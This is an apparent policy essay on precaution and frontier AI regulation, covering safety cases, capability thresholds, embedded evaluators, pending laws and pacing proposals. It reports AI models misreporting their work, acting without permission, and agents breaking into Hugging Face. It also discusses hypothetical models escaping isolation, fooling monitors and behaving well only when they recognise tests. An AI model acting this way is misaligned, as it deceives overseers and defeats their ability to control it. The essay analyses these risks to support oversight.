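Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's second volume of cases in 2013. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 regulations that somebody had called unnecessary, most of them from four publications. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had actually regulated and scientists later had at least 67 per cent confidence that the suspected danger did not exist.

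Four cases qualified as examples of unnecessary caution. American officials put warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because they thought it caused cancer in people, were slow to allow the irradiation of food, and had farmers plant extra maize against a crop disease that did not return. The fourth case began in January 1976, when a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population for $135 million and reached 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the vaccination campaign led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but other officials feared that they could not then distribute the doses in time.

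About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real dangers. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no government had acted on, complaints about only one of several dangers, and cases where reducing one danger would have increased another.

Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms in 88 cases is not the rate at which precaution fails. They started with complaints, not with a list of all precautionary rules, and they counted no unsettled case as a false alarm. If half of the unsettled cases later proved harmless and governments had regulated them all, the total would rise from four to about 19. Their definition also leaves out rules that respond to a real danger but do more harm than good. They do not count the halt in building American nuclear plants as a false alarm, because reactors can have accidents and produce waste. By that standard,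 Germany's nuclear phase-out would not count either, even if it made air pollution worse. The study does undermine critics' lists of false alarms, since many of the dangers on them were real.

### Restraint before the technology exists

Proteins in living things consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror life would reverse both. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but in December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that somebody could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss mirror bacteria. The viruses and amoebae that limit ordinary bacteria might also fail against mirror bacteria.

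Some of the 38 scientists had spent years working towards mirror organisms. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". This is a strong precautionary rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the organism. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of nobody still trying to build one. Little is lost under the rule, because chemists can still make single mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting medicines and cannot reproduce.

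A US policy published in July 2026 bars federal money for creating mirror organisms (Wain-Hobson, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). Researchers who break it can lose federal funding for up to five years (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). The policy also covers experiments that make ordinary germs more dangerous, a part that has been less popular. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports complaints that the policy's wording is vague. It also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis. As of September, no government had passed a law against mirror life.

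In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that waiting for signs of trouble would be useless, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to promise not to build mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and to work with China from the start. They also write that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, so the restraint may be less complete than it looked in 2025.

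The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington doubts the danger, and told Scientific American in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly and probably not survive well. Testing this directly would require creating the bacteria, although experiments on mirror molecules can answer parts of the question. The obstacles to creating mirror bacteria are shrinking. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board noted in March 2026 that laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material.

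### What the successes had in common

| Case | What people knew when they acted | Burden of proof | Later changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A plausible danger, with no observed harm | On researchers, in proportion to the estimated danger | Loosened after reassuring tests | Delayed experiments |
| US medicines | Thousands of injured babies, mostly abroad | On companies | Faster routes for serious diseases | Fewer and later drugs |
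| CFCs | A theory, then an ozone hole whose cause was in dispute | At first on critics | Tightened from half to a full phase-out | New equipment and substitutes |
| German reactors | A disaster abroad and a fairly reassuring review at home | In effect on the industry | Last closures slipped to 2023 | Deaths from coal smoke |
| GM crops in the EU | No established harm to health | On companies | National bans, then plans to exempt some gene-edited plants | Lost gains for farmers |
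| Asbestos | Decades of illness among workers | On workers and doctors | Tightened over a century | Tens of thousands of deaths in the Netherlands alone |
| Mirror life | A theory about an organism that does not exist | On anyone who wants to create it | None yet | Little so far |

Nobody can use this table to estimate how often restraint works, because historians remember these cases for how they turned out, and similar efforts have failed. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris went ahead and published. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists called it irresponsible to create gene-edited babies before the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Three years later, He Jiankui announced in China that he had created gene-edited babies.

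Restraint held for recombinant DNA and CFCs, and it has largely held so far for mirror life. In each case, few people could carry out the activity. Only a small number of laboratories could join DNA in 1974, and about 20 companies made most of the world's CFCs. Few people can train a frontier model for now either, but the United States and China, which have most of the necessary data centres, see each other as rivals, and thousands of people can modify a model once its weights are public.

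Outsiders could also monitor earlier technologies. Biologists had to publish their experiments to get credit for them, and CFCs can be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within about two years emissions had dropped again. Satellite images can show an AI data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Even OpenAI misread the warnings about its own agents before those agents broke into Hugging Face.

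Substitutes made the limits less of a burden. Biologists could use weakened bacteria, and manufacturers could fill spray cans with other gases. Someone who wants help with an essay can use last year's AI model, and a chemist may need only a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But a company whose investors are paying for the most capable model has no such substitute, and neither does a government that wants a military lead.

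The rules could become stricter or looser. NIH relaxed its guidelines after mouse experiments tested the feared hazard directly, and the Montreal Protocol has panels of scientists who report to governments at least every four years. AI companies revise their safety policies too, but they decide for themselves what justifies a change. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it said its tests had left the danger ambiguous. The mouse experiments gave biologists a much clearer answer, and AI researchers have no equally direct test for loss of control.

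Money may explain as much as all of these features. Genentech did not exist when Berg and his colleagues published their letter, and no company sells anything that depends on mirror life. CFCs are the closest comparison with AI because a large industry already depended on them, and DuPont came to support a phase-out partly because it expected to sell the replacements. To win similar support from AI companies for a limit on frontier models, governments would have to make safer systems profitable for those companies or apply the limit to their competitors too.

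## Requiring evidence of safety before each step

American drug companies test a new medicine for safety on animals, then on a few volunteers, then on larger groups of patients, and officials can stop them at each stage. A cautious rule for frontier models could work the same way. The developer would supply evidence of safety before each step that exposes more people or computers to the model, and would wait if the evidence was too weak.

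### One model from plan to release

Suppose a large developer is planning a new model. Before training, it estimates the model's abilities by extrapolating from earlier models, and checks that its computers can contain a system with those abilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to document these estimates and checks before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI wants a colleague to look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must answer it. A head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the file, and any of them can veto the run.

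During training, testers measure Kestrel against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, that require stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies typically call for tests during training and both before and after deployment, and that they set conditions for halting if the safeguards are inadequate. Suppose Kestrel breaks into two of ten practice networks, and the testers can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold. A cautious developer assumes it has and, if the stronger safeguards aren't ready, stops training until they are.

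Next, the developer wants its own staff to use Kestrel. The evidence must now show how the model behaves, because it will work with real files and passwords. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release to customers. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and keeps models off the live internet. A model's alignment matters more as it gets wider access. An internal advisory group may examine the decision to move a model to the next stage, and a committee of the board oversees that decision. If Kestrel fails the review, it stays in the sealed research environment.

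Outside auditors then check whether the evidence supports the developer's claims. They need access to the model, the test records and the staff who ran the tests. Under current agreements, they can publish an unfavourable finding but cannot block a release.

A limited release comes next, perhaps to 200 vetted organisations, with the most dangerous functions switched off. The developer learns how often users get round its safeguards and whether Kestrel behaves differently on real work. If the results are bad, the developer can narrow access or withdraw the model. It keeps monitoring the model after the wider release, and should reconsider its earlier decisions if there is a serious incident. A developer that publishes the weights gives up both the limited release and the later monitoring as checks.

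At every step except the audit, the developer judges its own evidence.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil platform after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its test results mean the system is safe, rather than just record which tests it ran, as it would on a checklist.

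Here is a short one for Kestrel's internal use:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If staff use Kestrel for three months, the chance that it breaks into another organisation is at most 1 per cent |
| Argument | Kestrel rarely tries to break out, the isolation stops most attempts, and a monitor catches most of the rest in time |
| Evidence on behaviour | No attempts in 300,000 realistic test tasks |
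| Evidence on isolation | 2 per cent of attempts got through in drills |
| Evidence on monitoring | The monitor missed 5 per cent of staged attempts |
| Gaps | The three safeguards may fail together, and Kestrel may have recognised the tests |

If something never happens in *n* trials, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The behaviour tests therefore allow for one attempt in every 100,000 tasks. If staff give Kestrel a million tasks in three months, it might make up to ten attempts. If the safeguards fail independently of each other,

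expected break-ins = 10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.01

which is roughly a 1 per cent chance, as claimed.

Either gap could invalidate this result. A model skilled enough to escape its isolation may also be able to fool the monitor. If the monitor misses every attempt that gets past the isolation, the chance of a break-in rises to about 18 per cent. The other, worse gap is that Kestrel may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. If it actually tries to break out in one of every 1,000 real tasks, the developer should expect about one break-in even if the safeguards are independent. A critic can see from the safety case which assumptions to attack, which a list of test scores would not reveal.

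*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that safety cases come from safety-critical industries, but those industries have also produced some bad ones. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had completed its safety case the year before. An official review found that the document was full of errors, largely because the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Someone who has already decided to proceed can write a safety case to justify the decision.

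OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the company's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. That would help with the Kestrel example, where the number of attempts matters more than how many succeeded.

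### How much risk is acceptable

The 1 per cent in Kestrel's claim is arbitrary. Other industries have numerical targets, and aviation's is the strictest. When regulators developed it, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flying hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one serious accident from system faults per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible faults that could destroy it, so each had to occur less than once per billion hours.

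American nuclear regulators use guideline figures of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 reactor-years. These follow from a 1986 goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' other risks of dying in an accident or of cancer.

Engineers can calculate such figures because they know how often pumps, valves and generators fail. They combine those rates into an estimate for the whole plant and compare it with decades of operation. The estimates can still be too optimistic. Counting Chernobyl and Fukushima, the world's reactors have had very large accidents more than ten times as often as once in 100,000 reactor-years, although many of those reactors did not have to meet the American figures.

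Nobody can do the same calculation for a frontier model. It has no parts with known failure rates. Copies of a model share the same faults, so a thousand agents may all fail at once. Criminals will also look for a request that gets round its safeguards, whereas a valve's failure rate doesn't depend on anyone trying to break it. And the developer replaces the model within months, before it has much of a track record.

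Testing alone cannot supply the missing evidence. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without one. Even the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would need more than 11 years to accumulate that many hours. The aviation industry has the same problem with software and does not try to assign a probability to software failure. Regulators instead require stricter methods of writing and checking code when a mistake could be fatal. This precedent is of limited help with AI models because nobody can trace their weights to written requirements, as engineers can with each line of an autopilot's code.

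The best available estimate of the risk from AI is a guess by experts, whose median answer is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Spread over a century, that would be about 0.1 per cent a year, which is 100 times the American figure for a large radioactive release from one reactor. The harm from an AI catastrophe could also be far greater.

Legislators have so far avoided setting a number. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the pending bill on large developers, treats mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This test has the same form as the comparison of expected losses and depends on the same unknown probability. It is also more permissive than the aviation rule. A model expected to bring $500 billion of benefits would pass even with a 10 per cent chance of causing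 $1 trillion of damage, whereas an airline can't offset a higher chance of crashing by carrying more passengers.

Without a number for the overall risk, officials could still set limits on things that testers can measure, such as how often a model exceeds its instructions or how many staged attacks a monitor misses, and tighten those limits over time. If a system exceeded the limits, officials would have good reason to wait, although staying within them would not prove that catastrophe is unlikely.

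### Why a clean test result proves little

One success proves that a model has a dangerous ability, but many failures don't rule it out. Suppose testers ask Kestrel 100 times to break into a well-defended network, and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be almost 3 per cent, and at that rate a criminal group that tried 1,000 times would get in about 30 times. Users may also find better instructions or connect the model to better tools after the tests. Developers therefore try hard to draw out a model's full ability, sometimes with its safeguards removed, but nobody can be sure that they have tried everything.

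Models that recognise tests make this worse, since they can behave well or hide an ability only during tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI would measure how often its models show signs of recognising a test and block progress above a set level. It would also hide models' written reasoning from the automated graders used in training, because a model penalised for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Hiding the reasoning from graders keeps it more informative, but a model could still recognise a test without mentioning it.

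The developer produces most of the evidence, and it wants to release the model. This conflict of interest remains even if officials have the power to refuse. America's aviation regulator had to approve the Boeing 737 Max, but it let Boeing employees do much of the checking, and the company was able to hide the aircraft's limitations.

Requirements can also favour large companies, which can more easily afford the fixed cost of meeting them. The usual answer is to make duties proportional. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs asks for mandatory national rules that apply only to the handful of laboratories with the most capable models, with duties that grow with capability and risk. OpenAI would have to follow such rules, although they would cost it relatively little.

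The FRONTIER Act would place more duties on larger AI developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, every covered developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the government of critical incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would need continuous assessment by a licensed outsider.

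Spending is a poor measure of danger, though. A company that spent $9 billion on a model as capable as its rivals' would avoid the strictest tier. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the bill would miss a growing number of dangerous models as training became more efficient.

### Outsiders inside the company

Independent evaluators are the main proposed answer to the problem of developers judging themselves. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place "embedded assessors" inside the company. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports the terms. Apollo will have six people there for four months, examining four claims about whether models covertly work against their developer:

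1. Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, monitors could detect the reasoning.

Each of these claims compensates for weaknesses in the others, as the parts of a good safety case should. For example, if models hide their intentions during tests, those intentions may still be detectable in the training data or records of real use. Goodfire will examine a model's internals during training, which could help if the model's written reasoning is misleading.

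OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

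Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees who are not on an approved list can contact Apollo's assessors, but the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks a manager has ignored a warning may well not want OpenAI to be told. OpenAI replies that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

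Von Arx's complaint is serious because OpenAI's staff received warnings weeks before the Hugging Face breach. An assessor who could read internal messages might have noticed those warnings, but one who saw only selected test results probably would not have.

The arrangement also depends on the company's consent. The FRONTIER Act would instead give assessors of the largest developers a legal right to demand unredacted records at any time. It would forbid auditors and developers from having financial interests in each other, though the developer would still choose and pay its auditor. The government could revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified were inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give assessors a reason to report problems that a company paying for a voluntary audit may not want to hear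 about.

### What happened at OpenAI's gates

OpenAI's own rules, the Preparedness Framework, set "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous abilities. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company moved Astra's training into more tightly isolated environments, and much of the work stayed paused until those were ready. Monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

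On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Reaching the threshold led to stricter conditions on the release but did not prevent it. This is how a capability threshold should work if the safeguards are good enough, but it was OpenAI that decided they were.

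The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but announced on 28 September that it would not. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. She said it also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

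The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a release. Anthropic had launched a strong competitor, Claude Opus 5.5, only six days earlier, so OpenAI gave up something by waiting. But Altman described the decision as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. Customers dislike an agent that lies to them about its work. The decision does not show what OpenAI would do in a harder case, where customers like a model that is dangerous to other people.

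OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning; internal use and release have separate reviews. The guidelines provide for a public account of serious incidents and an automatic pause if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thinks procedures like these are not enough. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he left after three and a half years, complaining that the company rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations, with several independent layers to catch human error. The Nimrod review supports him on the importance of culture, since the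 people who prepared that aircraft's safety case had also followed a procedure.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act imposes the strictest duties now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need its approval before releasing one.

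Separate rules cover high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Providers will have to test and document these systems before selling them. In most cases they will certify the systems themselves, but some products will need a certificate from an outside body. In July, legislators postponed these duties to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The outside certificate comes closest to permission, but it applies to particular products and not to the training of a frontier model.

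California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical incidents to the state and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law does not specify which tests they must run or what results are good enough. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires similar disclosures, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not include that ban.

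Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws as a closely related frontier-safety statute. It lists the group's subjects as transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and does not include prior approval.

These laws were written mostly for model releases and cover internal use less thoroughly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the California and European laws, applies to models it has released, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

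Rep. Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would explicitly cover internal use, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, use or release upon finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. If the developer challenged the order, the secretary would have to justify it. So the bill would make developers disclose much more, but the government would still bear the burden of proof for stopping them.

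*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill contains little on how to set up the new office, even though the office must write its main regulations within 180 days, grant licences and review a stream of reports. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new one begins in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

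The White House Accord, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is a set of promises. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as self-regulation, and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to CNA (2026), the signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and announce a process for monitoring their models' alignment by 31 December, when their external auditors are also due. The White House says only that companies "will aim to" have a committee of independent directors review compliance by 31 January 2027, the deadline for minimum internal standards.

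| Law or agreement | Disclosure | Testing or audit | Permission before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Yes, mainly to regulators | Testing required | No, but the Commission can order withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (postponed) | Yes | Testing required before sale | An outside certificate for some products |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Whatever the developer's framework promises | No |
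| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Mostly as in California | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Closely related to the California and New York laws | No |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Yes | Annual audit, and continuous assessment of the largest developers | No, but the government could suspend a model |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Some | External auditor | No |

American developers have nevertheless faced something close to a licensing requirement. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staff member argues that the review was voluntary only in name. By his account, the administration soon revoked public access to Anthropic's model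 Fable, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request.

His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to show to get approval. Because there was no known standard, he expected officials to refuse every request. A developer then bears the burden of proof without knowing what evidence would meet it. This is worse for the company than a published licensing rule, and it gives the public no assurance that the approved models are safe.

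According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed in December that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold, but left open who would enforce this. A bill introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

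## Slowing or stopping the growth of capabilities

A developer that must show evidence before each step can still move as fast as it can produce that evidence. Other proposals call for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow without necessarily stopping that growth. For years, mainly campaigners and academics wanted such limits, but on 30 November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for them.

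### Five kinds of limit

| Measure | What it limits | How officials would measure it | How a developer could get round it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Building superintelligence at all | Tests against a legal definition | Stop just short of the definition, or move abroad | Scientific agreement and public support, or nothing |
| Limits on inputs | Computing power or AI labour used in AI research | Audits of what the chips are doing | Pass research off as customer service | Officials relax the limits as safety improves |
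| Ceiling on capability | How able any model may become | A score that all developers share | Improve the model in ways the score misses | Better ways to monitor models |
| Delayed release | Public access to a finished model | The release date | Use the model internally | Good test results, or the end of a fixed period |
| Emergency shutdown | A system already in use | Reports of serious incidents | Fail to report, or dispute that the incident counts | Officials withdraw the order |

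The best-known call for a prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published in October 2025. Its signatories wanted nobody to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw much less capable systems, including any that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models on sale today already qualify. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. But the ban on superintelligence would be permanent, according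 to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), so evidence of safety would not lift it.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes several limits on inputs. It suggests starting with a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, which inspectors could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A longer-lasting rule might reserve 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. By Gan's square-root rule, a company that cut capability research from 50 to 5 per cent of its computing power would progress about a third as fast.

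Auditors would not have to judge whether the safety research was genuine, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the share devoted to it. Any capability advance the company hid there would reach its competitors. The drawback is that the advance would also reach foreign laboratories and criminals.

Alternatively, officials could limit AI labour by letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks less than a fifth as long as the newest one can. Auditors could check a finishing date fairly easily, but they would still have to identify which uses of a model count as AI research.

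A fixed limit on computing power weakens as methods improve, because the same 5 per cent yields more capability every year. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that officials measure capability and adjust the shares. Ideally, they would limit risk itself, for example to a 1 per cent existential risk per month. That limit is surprisingly lax, since it allows a risk of about 11 per cent a year, more than Ord's guess for AI over the whole century.

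Delaying a model's release is the easiest of the five measures to check. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, does not count it as pacing, because laboratories keep building more capable models in the meantime. A delay gives testers time to find out how criminals might misuse a model, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, in which an unreleased model did most of the damage.

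The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, deals with emergencies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, and could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It covers an operator that offers such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

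Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have applied to the breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. It would also give companies 15 days to report an incident, whereas OpenAI began stopping its tests eight days after its agents first ran code at Hugging Face. No company could shut down a model that had already been published.

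### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They argue that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve and as people's own abilities grow.

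A ceiling needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity eight days earlier. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability *p* to each token, a word or part of a word, that actually comes next. Then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

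OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of this figure for the company's models, measured on its internal code. The middle column below shows the corresponding typical probability for the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
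| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Major new results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached when he wrote) | about 50% | Unknown |

Nobody predicted which ability would appear at which perplexity score. Pachocki sees this as a reason to use the measure, because a limit on perplexity could hold back dangerous abilities that no tester has thought of. He wants developers to agree on a score they will not pass until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

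He admits that a capability ceiling based on perplexity has four weaknesses. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. A perplexity score does not correspond to any task people care about. It also leaves out improvements made after pre-training, such as step-by-step reasoning. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, a tiny improvement in the score could mean a large gain in ability, and a ceiling set slightly wrong could allow that gain.

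The most damaging weakness is that the score leaves out later training. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over part of that period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 3 hours. A ceiling just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A ceiling would also give companies a reason to spend more on reinforcement learning, or to make a model look weaker than it was by keeping text that resembles the test out of training.

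OpenAI's figures come from private code, so outsiders cannot check them. Microsoft's head of AI objects that different laboratories' scores cannot be compared directly, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thinks perplexity is still a much better basis for pacing AI development than computing power, because so much recent progress has come from efficiency. This is a reasonable argument for using perplexity as one measure among several, as OpenAI proposes. Pachocki has not yet suggested a number for the first limit.

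### How the companies changed their position

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and none paused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the request made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reason was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

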